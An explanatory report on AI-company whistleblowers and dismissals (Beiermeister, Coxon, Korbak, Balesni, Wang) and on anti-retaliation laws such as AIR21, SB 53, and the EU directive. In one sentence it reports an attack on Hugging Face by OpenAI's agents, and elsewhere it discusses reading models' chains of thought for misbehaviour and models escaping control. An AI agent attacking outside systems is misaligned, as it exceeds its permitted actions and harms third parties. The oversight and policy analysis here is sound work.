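Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, and her team wrote the rules for how people could use its products. In late 2025 the company was planning an "adult mode" that would let users have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. She told colleagues she opposed it. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, she also thought OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak and that the company could not reliably keep teenagers away from adult content.

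An OpenAI executive who had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode" was dismissed in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised (Thubron, 2026, *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*).

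Landymore is suspicious of OpenAI, partly because Beiermeister had started a mentoring programme for women there. But the programme could equally explain why a male colleague felt excluded. The timing of her dismissal also proves little on its own. Her job as an executive was to argue about product rules, so almost any dismissal would have come soon after a disagreement. OpenAI has published no evidence for the allegation.

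Beiermeister objected internally to a product that was probably lawful. She lost a senior post and presumably her unvested shares. She is now a partner at Founders Fund, a prominent venture capital firm, according to its staff page, *Peter Thiel*, which presents her safety work at OpenAI as one of her qualifications. That is a good job, but she now chooses investments and no longer decides what a frontier model may do.

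### Resignations in the autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who trained new models, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned on 8 September with a public post warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views a day later, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

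Mills's headline calls Coxon a whistleblower, but Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of wrongdoing. His post warned of a danger that did not involve breaking the law. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would come under pressure to do so.

Coxon gave up a good deal of money by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest. His first shares would have vested in early November, less than two weeks before the company's shares began trading. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, around the time he joined, and the listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Mills does not give the size of Coxon's grant. Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, which gave him a financial interest in one of Anthropic's rivals.

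Coxon thought that giving up the shares made him more believable, because he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He had a point, since a shareholder's warning that AI is terrifyingly powerful can look like advertising. But giving up shares is expensive, and people with children or a mortgage can't easily do it.

Anthropic did not immediately comment on Coxon's departure, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger was speaking for himself, but few of the whistleblowers in the drug industry can have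 had a senior colleague publicly agree with them the next day. Within a week, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the idea of pacing AI development.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its major releases, and he explained his decision in an essay in *The Atlantic* whose headline called OpenAI's culture broken, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Someone in that job knows better than almost anyone whether a published safety report is accurate.

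### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The background is a dispute about how far people can follow an AI model's thinking. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026 some people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included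 OpenAI's chief scientist. By August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, and that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit investigating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically. Korbak had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access.

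On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. To find the source, OpenAI's security staff called in several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and the three deny ever sharing any outside the company.

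They also dispute the reasons for their dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake, which she reported immediately.

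OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described. They declined to explain further, saying that the company keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself, which makes it harder to understand what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

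Several observers have taken the researchers' side. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that OpenAI had promised to share information with outside evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. Thezvi suspects that OpenAI has deliberately become vaguer about its reasons for dismissals, because telling Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong made the company look worse.

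But an employer that had caught someone leaking might say very little, to avoid a lawsuit or a second leak. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce an ordinary rule strictly against people it already finds troublesome. The deleted messages might have settled part of the argument. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and he may be right, but the practice also leaves an honest employee without those messages to show an investigator.

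The three lost their jobs and probably a lot of unvested shares. Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI after leading an influential 2025 paper on chains of thought, so they had been there for less than two years, and at least half of a grant that vests over four years would have been unvested. Wang says that people inside OpenAI were also hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. If so, the rumours could reach their future employers, because staff move constantly between these companies.

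On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. It urged the company to keep working with outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to state clearly how employees may deal with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. It has since reported a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

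Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders at all. Companies that invite auditors in need employees to answer questions frankly, and those employees need to know beforehand which answers could get them fired. Anthropic gave its employees some guidance when it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It said employees should share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, such as model architecture. Under a rule like that, a researcher can at least check whether an answer is allowed before giving it.

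### Is there blacklisting in AI?

None of these people has clearly been shut out of the field. Anthropic hired Leike shortly after he publicly criticised OpenAI, and later employed Izmailov, whom OpenAI had dismissed over an alleged leak. METR has hired Greenblatt even though OpenAI's investigators named him as a suspected leaker. Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister all found influential positions. At least some AI employers have behaved differently from the groups in Reuben and Stephenson's experiment.

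One reason may be that the industry is divided. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI themselves, so a critic of OpenAI's approach to safety can look like a natural recruit. Unlike pharmaceutical sales, AI also has non-profit organisations that want people with inside experience and do not much mind a public dispute with a developer. But they rarely pay as much as the developers do, and they cannot offer shares in a company worth a trillion dollars. A researcher who moves to one may keep a career and a reputation but lose most of their future income.

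These cases are weak evidence that speaking out is safe, because they involve people whose names reached the newspapers, and most of them had rare skills when companies were competing fiercely for staff. Many senior people moved between developers in the same years without reporting anything. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* mentions John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who went to Anthropic and then to the start-up Thinking Machines. Leike might have had his pick of jobs whatever he said. An engineer with two years' experience and no public following might not, and journalists are unlikely to report it if companies decline to interview her.

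Several of these people founded their own organisations, but it is also hard to tell from this whether speaking out limited their other job options. Aschenbrenner may have preferred running a fund to working in a laboratory, or he may have suspected that no laboratory would hire him. Only his job applications, if he made any, could show which. People can also choose to leave frontier developers. Someone like Coxon, who thinks no company should be building these systems, has little reason to apply to another one.

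A reputation for leaking may do more damage than a reputation for criticism. Even a company that enjoys hearing a rival criticised has its own secrets to protect, and may not want to hire someone whose last employer accused them of leaking, even if the accusation is unproven. Izmailov's move to Anthropic suggests that such an accusation need not end a career, but his is only one case, and he never became a public critic. Korbak, Balesni and Wang are a better test because they were both outspoken and accused. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote the chain-of-thought paper with them and know how good their work is. If the three apply to those companies and receive no offers over the next year or two, a lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason.

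## How well do laws against retaliation protect a career in other industries?

American nuclear and aviation workers have had their own laws against retaliation for decades, and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act borrows much of their procedure. The record of those laws is a useful guide to what a similar one could do for an AI researcher. Nuclear and aviation workers first file their complaints with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. OSHA was still enforcing 25 whistleblower laws in July 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *National Whistleblower Day Highlights Worker Protections Against Retaliation* (2026).

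### A mechanic's complaint

AIR21, the aviation law Congress passed in 2000, protects people who report a violation of air safety rules to their employer or to the federal government. An airline mechanic who tells his supervisor that colleagues are signing off landing-gear inspections they never carried out has therefore made a protected report, even if he never speaks to an official. Aviation rules are so detailed that most serious dangers involve a violation of at least one, so having to report a violation is less of an obstacle than it would be in AI.

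On 1 March the airline dismisses Daniel for bad timekeeping. He has 90 days from learning of the dismissal, until 30 May, to complain to OSHA, and he doesn't need a special form. But someone who has just lost a job may well spend those three months looking for another one or hoping the company will reconsider, and OSHA can dismiss a late complaint without considering its merits. Deadlines under other laws range from 30 days, for some environmental complaints, to 180 days (OSHA, 2021).

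OSHA tells the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, about the complaint. OSHA then has 60 days under the procedure in the Federal Register (2003) to hear the airline's side, investigate and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the airline retaliated. If so, it can order the airline to take Daniel back at once, even if the airline contests the finding.

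Either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, a Labor Department official who hears witnesses and considers the case afresh. The loser can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal court, but no jury hears the case at any stage, according to the National Law Review. Over the past ten years, the courts have upheld more than 95% of the board decisions they reviewed, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

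If Daniel wins, he can get his job back, his lost pay, compensation for other harm such as distress, and his reasonable legal costs. But the FAA warns workers that the law protects them "only after the fact of discrimination" and that filing a complaint gives them no special status at work.

### Who has to prove what

Daniel has to show that his report was a "contributing factor" in his dismissal, meaning that it more likely than not played some part in the decision, even a small one alongside other reasons. He also has to show that the airline knew or suspected he had made the report.

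If he succeeds, the airline must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed him anyway. It might win by showing that it had dismissed every other mechanic who was late as often that year. If several of those mechanics had received only a warning, it would probably lose.

The leading case on this test is that of Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities at the Swiss bank UBS and had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him in early 2012 and said it was cutting staff. A jury found for Murray in 2017, and he won $903,300, including $653,300 in back pay, plus almost $1.77 million for legal fees, according to the law firm Miller Nash. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 2022 because the trial judge had not told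 jurors that Murray had to prove that UBS intended to retaliate.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. A manager who moves a whistleblower out of a job in the sincere belief that they would be happier elsewhere can therefore still break the law. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024) notes that about a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the same test, including the aviation and nuclear laws.

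The ruling matters a good deal to other whistleblowers, since employers seldom write down their motives, but it helped Murray less. In February 2025, thirteen years after UBS dismissed him, the appeals court cancelled his verdict again and ordered a new trial, this time because the judge had told jurors to ask whether his reports "tended to" affect the decision rather than whether they did. The legal fees in his case were nearly twice the damages, so few people could bring a similar case unless a lawyer agreed to wait for payment.

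### Aviation, nuclear power and finance

Aviation workers have the shortest deadline of the three groups. They also cannot take their case to court until the final appeal, however long the Labor Department takes to decide it.

Nuclear workers have 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with OSHA, which is supposed to finish investigating within 30 days. If the Labor Department has made no final decision after a year, the worker can start again in federal court. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants, can also punish an operator for retaliating. The worker gets no money from its fines, but they give operators another reason not to retaliate.

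In finance, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders or certain other frauds. They too have 180 days to complain, but they can go to federal court if they have no final decision after only 180 days, and can have a jury there, as Murray did. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adds a separate right to sue for double back pay, but only for people who told the SEC before their employer retaliated. Someone who complained only to a manager can't use it.

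The law as written protects a bank's employee better than a mechanic. But workers in all three industries must normally start with OSHA, and most cases end there.

### How the complaints end

OSHA's public data listing, updated in March 2026, still linked to outcomes for the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. That year, OSHA closed 3,649 retaliation cases. It upheld 23, recorded settlements in 868 and dismissed 2,154. Workers withdrew another 562 and took 42 to federal court.

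Most of those cases fell under the general workplace safety law. It has a weaker procedure, in which the worker depends on the Labor Department to sue. Adding up the yearly tables that OSHA published for 2018 to 2023 gives a better picture of the three industries:

| Outcome at OSHA, fiscal years 2018–2023 | Aviation | Nuclear power | Sarbanes-Oxley | All laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
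| Settled | 17% | 27% | 19% | 24% |
| Dismissed | 68% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Withdrawn | 12% | 11% | 10% | 16% |
| Taken to a federal court | 0% | 4% | 11% | 2% |
| Number of cases | 484 | 159 | 803 | 19,003 |

OSHA decided in favour of aviation workers 13 times in six years and nuclear workers twice, so its power to order employers to reinstate workers immediately helps very few people. Nearly everyone who receives anything at this stage does so through a settlement, and the tables don't include the amounts.

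The pattern goes back to at least 2007. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that 21% of complaints closed that year ended in the worker's favour, nearly all through settlements. The true figure might have been 19%, because OSHA's records contained errors.

OSHA has often missed its legal deadlines for investigations. In 2001, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that OSHA was missing the 30-day limit for nuclear cases. In a later sample of cases from one OSHA region, 88% had overrun their legal time limits, by an average of 634 days (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2021). In the same sample, 96% of cases lacked some essential part of an investigation.

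OSHA has improved since then. In the 2025 fiscal year it assigned special teams to its oldest cases, and the average age of an open investigation fell from about 185 days to 151, according to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. That average covers only cases still open, so it does not show how long finished investigations took. The hearing stage took a median of 10 months that year, according to the Office of Administrative Law Judges' *Quarterly Report on Case Inventory for 1st Quarter FY 2026*, and appeals to the review board averaged almost nine. A complaint that goes through all three stages might therefore take about two years. It could take longer, because the median for hearings presumably includes cases that settled early.

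Delays may soon get worse again. The judges received 418 whistleblower cases in 2025, up from 230 in 2022. The Department of Labor expects their backlog of whistleblower and some other cases to grow from 14 months' work in 2025 to 22 months' in 2027. OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114. The department has also proposed moving responsibility for 24 of the 25 laws, including those for aviation, nuclear power and finance, to a new Office of Civil Rights, along with 38 of the remaining staff. According to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, nobody yet knows how this would affect investigations.

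### What the figures leave out

The dismissal rate of 57% and the success rate of 25% do not measure how many of these workers suffered retaliation. OSHA may dismiss a complaint because the worker filed it late, the law did not cover the employer or the evidence was thin. A company may settle a weak claim because a settlement costs less than a lawyer. Some workers may have withdrawn their complaints because they found a better job or ran out of money.

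Many complaints also never become cases. OSHA received 14,125 complaints in fiscal year 2025 and opened 3,352 cases. Some of the rest belonged with another agency, but the totals do not show how many came from people who had suffered retaliation and missed a deadline or left out a detail.

Complaint counts also leave out people who never complain, who may not know the law exists or may have signed away their claims in return for severance pay. The counts don't show how many people reported a danger and kept their jobs either, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of retaliation. New nuclear cases fell from 31 in 2018 to 13 in 2023. Nuclear operators may now treat whistleblowers better, but workers may equally have stopped reporting dangers or decided that complaining to OSHA wasn't worth the trouble. Surveys such as the one in New Zealand have faults, but they are a better guide to how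 common retaliation is.

### John Barnett at Boeing

John Barnett worked for Boeing for about three decades and was a quality manager at its 787 airliner factory in South Carolina. He complained that workers were fitting substandard parts and leaving sharp metal shavings close to electrical wiring. The FAA confirmed some of his concerns, including that the factory had lost track of at least 53 defective parts.

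Barnett complained to OSHA under the aviation law in January 2017. He said managers had harassed him and held back his career because he kept raising problems. Boeing denied this. He retired that year. OSHA had 60 days to investigate but took more than three years, then decided against him. Barnett asked for a hearing, and a judge set one for June 2024.

He died by suicide on 9 March 2024, in Charleston, where he had been giving evidence to the lawyers for both sides. He was 62. His family later sued Boeing over his death and settled.

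The aviation law let Barnett's lawyers demand documents from Boeing and question its managers under oath, and it let him continue his case after OSHA decided against him. But in seven years he never got a hearing, let alone his job back or any back pay. No judge ruled on whether Boeing had retaliated, so the case doesn't prove that it did. Nobody can say how much the wait contributed to his death. The case does show that a worker can pursue a claim for years without a judge ruling on whether the employer broke the law.

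### Damage that is hard to repair

OSHA's list of forbidden retaliation includes blacklisting and failure to hire. If Daniel's old supervisor phones another airline and calls him a troublemaker, the call may well be illegal, and so may that airline's decision to reject him because of it.

Like Hannah, he has trouble finding out who made the decision and what they knew. The contributing-factor test makes it easier to prove why an employer acted, but only once the worker can identify the decision-maker and show that they knew about the report.

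A lost reference is similar. A settlement can require the airline to confirm Daniel's employment dates and say nothing bad about him. But dates alone look odd next to another applicant's warm letter, and the settlement is unlikely to stop a former colleague from informally giving an honest-sounding warning.

The passage of time also harms Daniel's career. Two years after his dismissal, he has a gap in his working life, and somebody else has his old job. The judge can order the airline to take him back, but he would be working for people he has just accused under oath, which may be why such orders are rare, according to the paper on re-employment. Back pay usually covers what he would have earned, less what he earned elsewhere. The promotion he might have had and the skills he would have kept up are much harder to value. Daniel's trade changes slowly, but a machine-learning researcher who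 spends two years away from frontier models would return to a very different field.

OSHA acknowledges that a large backlog might also make other workers less willing to report hazards, because they fear it would take too long to investigate any retaliation.

### Does the law prevent retaliation?

Supporters of these laws reasonably reply that complaint figures leave out the main benefit, which is deterring retaliation. A manager who knows that dismissing a whistleblower could mean two years of hearings may leave the person alone, so there is no complaint to count.

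Employers' lawyers take the risk of retaliation claims seriously. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey advises employers to train managers about retaliation, document their decisions carefully and consult a lawyer early. Training could well prevent some retaliation. Careful records help an honest employer show that it had good grounds for a dismissal, but they also help a dishonest employer invent them.

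There is little direct evidence on how well these laws protect careers. Dyck and colleagues compared frauds before and after Sarbanes-Oxley, but they measured whether people reported, not whether companies punished those who did. A better test would follow people who reported similar problems in two states, before and after one of the states passed a law against retaliation, and compare how many still had their jobs a few years later.

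The three laws seem to give companies a fairly weak financial incentive not to retaliate. None of them allows punitive damages, so a company that loses usually pays roughly what the worker lost, plus legal costs, with double back pay under the Dodd-Frank Act as the main exception. Only about one aviation complaint in five ends with a settlement or a finding for the worker, and some victims never complain. A company that considered only money might often decide that getting rid of a troublesome employee was worth the risk. But managers also worry about publicity, regulators and days of questioning by lawyers, so the laws are probably a stronger deterrent than this suggests. They probably work better against crude retaliation, such as dismissing someone the day after a report, than against slowly giving them worse assignments.

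### Telling NASA instead

American aviation also has a reporting system that relies on neither lawsuits nor rewards. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA is easier for them to trust because it has no power to punish anyone in aviation. According to the FAA, NASA staff remove names and other identifying details from the reports, look for patterns and publish what they find for airlines and the FAA itself.

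Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude for a minute, but nobody is hurt. If she reports it to NASA, a regulation quoted by NASA (2021) bars the FAA from using her report to take action against her. The FAA may still find out from radar records. It can then record a violation, but will waive the penalty if she reported promptly, the mistake was not deliberate and she has had no other violation in the past five years. The law firm Shackelford stresses that the finding stays on her record even if the penalty is waived.

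The confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of these to the relevant authorities with the reporter's name attached.

This system suits near misses, honest mistakes, confusing instructions and badly designed equipment. The person who knows most about such a problem is often the one who made the mistake, and who mainly fears the regulator. Each report may be trivial, but if forty pilots misread the same chart, somebody should redraw it. The waiver also costs the government almost nothing, whereas a reward for every near miss would be expensive and might encourage people to invent them.

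NASA's reporting system is poorly suited to deliberate wrongdoing. The FAA can't use a report to NASA for enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime, and once NASA has removed the names, investigators can't ask the report's author further questions. A waiver from the FAA also doesn't stop an airline from dismissing someone whose account it recognises. A similar system for AI would suit a colleague of Hannah's who had left the unfiltered attempts out of the safety report by mistake and wanted other companies to avoid the same error, but it would do little about a manager who had knowingly published the false figure.

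## Which laws protect AI employees who report?

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI companies, so in December 2026 an AI employee's protection depends mainly on where they work and what they report. Most people who build frontier models work in California, where SB 53 has applied since January. New York relies on a law that covers every industry, Illinois combines a general law with a new one on AI, and EU countries follow a common directive. Securities laws also protect some people who report that a company has misled investors. The last row of the table shows a bill that has not passed.

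| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | What the employer may not do | What they may recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Violations of any law | Government agencies, managers, internal investigators | Retaliate, or forbid reports | Damages, legal costs |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Retaliate, or forbid reports by rule or contract | Damages, legal costs, an early court order |
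| New York's general law | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Violations, substantial and specific dangers to the public | Public bodies, supervisors | Retaliate | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois's general law | Employees | Violations, substantial and specific dangers to the public | Government agencies, supervisors | Retaliate | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs |
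| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably the same group as SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of SB 315 | Attorney general's hotline, internal channel | Retaliate | No right to sue under the AI law itself |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, applicants, former staff, shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Internal channel, authorities, sometimes the public | Retaliate, including by blacklisting | Compensation and interim relief, set by each country |
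| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud on shareholders, breaches of SEC rules | Supervisors, federal agencies, Congress | Retaliate | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, current or former | AI-related breaches of federal law, security failures, neglected dangers | Supervisors, agencies, Congress | Retaliate, including by blacklisting | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs |

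### California's two groups of employees

California's general law protects every employee who reports a suspected violation of any law. SB 53 expanded what employees can report by giving frontier developers new duties. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

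Any employee can report a breach of these duties. If Hannah's company knew that its model had succeeded in 31 attempts out of 100 and published 3, she could probably report a misleading statement, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this is the first time that employees have had protection for correcting what a company says about its own safety framework. (The institute is LawAI under its full name.)

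SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. The definition, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore excludes a model that helps terrorists plan a huge attack with ordinary explosives, or one that carries out a cyberattack under a person's direction.

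This extra protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most staff who work on safety in some way probably qualify, and perhaps anyone responsible for information security. But a court could limit the phrase to the safety team, or even to the few members who handle catastrophic risks, so an engineer considering a report cannot be sure of qualifying.

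A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, is not on that list. Someone who reports a violation to that office can rely on the general whistleblower law, but may have no protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

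SB 53 uses the same contributing-factor test as the aviation law. It differs most from the older federal laws in how early a court can step in. According to the text published by FindLaw, an employee can ask for a temporary order as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. If such an order kept a researcher in her job, her shares could presumably keep vesting while the case continued, which could be worth far more than back pay three years later.

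Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported and inform directors every quarter, leaving out any director or officer the report accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected by the ban on retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

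### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's early drafts would have protected contractors, board members and all employees. The San Francisco Public Press found that dozens of lines of the bill changed between 2 and 5 September 2025, about a week before the legislature's final hearings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Not every change weakened the law, since one version that LawAI discussed set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries.

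The Signals Network, which supports tech whistleblowers, had backed an early draft but called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objected that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a model might do. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar point and notes that New York protects reports of danger to even one person. It adds that developers hire contractors for important safety work, such as attacking models to find weaknesses.

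Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor, replied that the law had to protect companies' trade secrets as well as the public. He thought covering too many people would increase the number who might misuse the protections. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes. He called protecting reports about practices that may be legal a bold step, although laws for other industries had already protected such reports for years.

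SB 53 protects reports only to officials and within the company, and California exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The attorney general may share a report with other parts of government but must first consider the risk to trade secrets. A contractor who already knows a trade secret would therefore add little risk of exposing it by telling the attorney general. Gandhi's argument would be stronger if the law protected people who went to newspapers.

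Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a foreseeable risk, so Wiener was right to say that a warning can come before any harm. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the law mostly protects people only after somebody has suffered harm, a common criticism that seems to be wrong. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do involve harm that has already happened, but those incidents determine which employees the law covers, not what they may report.

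The penalty is harder to defend, because California can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating, which a company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company much more. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) notes that a successful employee can recover damages and legal fees under the general law. Employees also have longer to act than an airline mechanic does. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* lists a one-year deadline for most complaints to the state's Labor Commissioner.

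Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises SB 53 but welcomes its internal reporting channel and its requirement to tell staff about their rights. However, a protected report may not lead to action. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

### New York and Illinois

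New York's RAISE Act does not protect employees, although an earlier draft would have, as the headline of Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* shows. Supporters of the final version could argue that AI workers in New York did not need a special clause. The state's general law already protects people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if that conduct is legal. It has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and it covers many contractors and applies regardless of job title.

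A New York employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. New York's law also allows punitive damages for wilful or malicious retaliation. For someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, it is therefore better than SB 53 in nearly every respect, but most people who train frontier models don't work in New York.

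The attorney general's call for tips in September 2026 did not change which laws protect employees. Her portal lets people report confidentially, but the general law still determines whether an employer may punish them for it. Mondaq warns companies that acting against someone who has filed a complaint, or may be considering one, carries significant legal risk. From 1 January 2027 she will be able to take legal action against developers that break the RAISE Act, which will make it easier for her to act on tips about false safety disclosures.

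Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. The law bans retaliation against covered employees who report violations of the Act or substantial dangers to public safety from catastrophic AI risks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A Senate amendment published by the Illinois General Assembly defined "covered employee" in almost the same words as California's law, so engineers in Illinois may face the same uncertainty about whether they are covered.

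Illinois's frontier AI law requires almost exactly the same anonymous internal channel as California's SB 53, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an advance. The new requirement is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, which will give employees auditors to talk to as well. Employees can also use the attorney general's existing hotline for workers.

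The new Act's weakness is that it gives employees no right to sue. However, the same bill amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. LawAI describes that Act as covering every employee who believes in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. An Illinois employee may well be better off using that older law. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor, defended SB 315 as a way to put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. That is a good reason to protect early warnings, whichever employee gives them.

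### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learn about through their work. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A worker can report internally or go straight to an authority, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online channel for AI whistleblowers in late 2025.

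The directive covers more people than any of the American state laws. It can protect job applicants, trainees, shareholders and people who work for a developer's contractors or suppliers, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer for someone else's report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks SB 53's omission of relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

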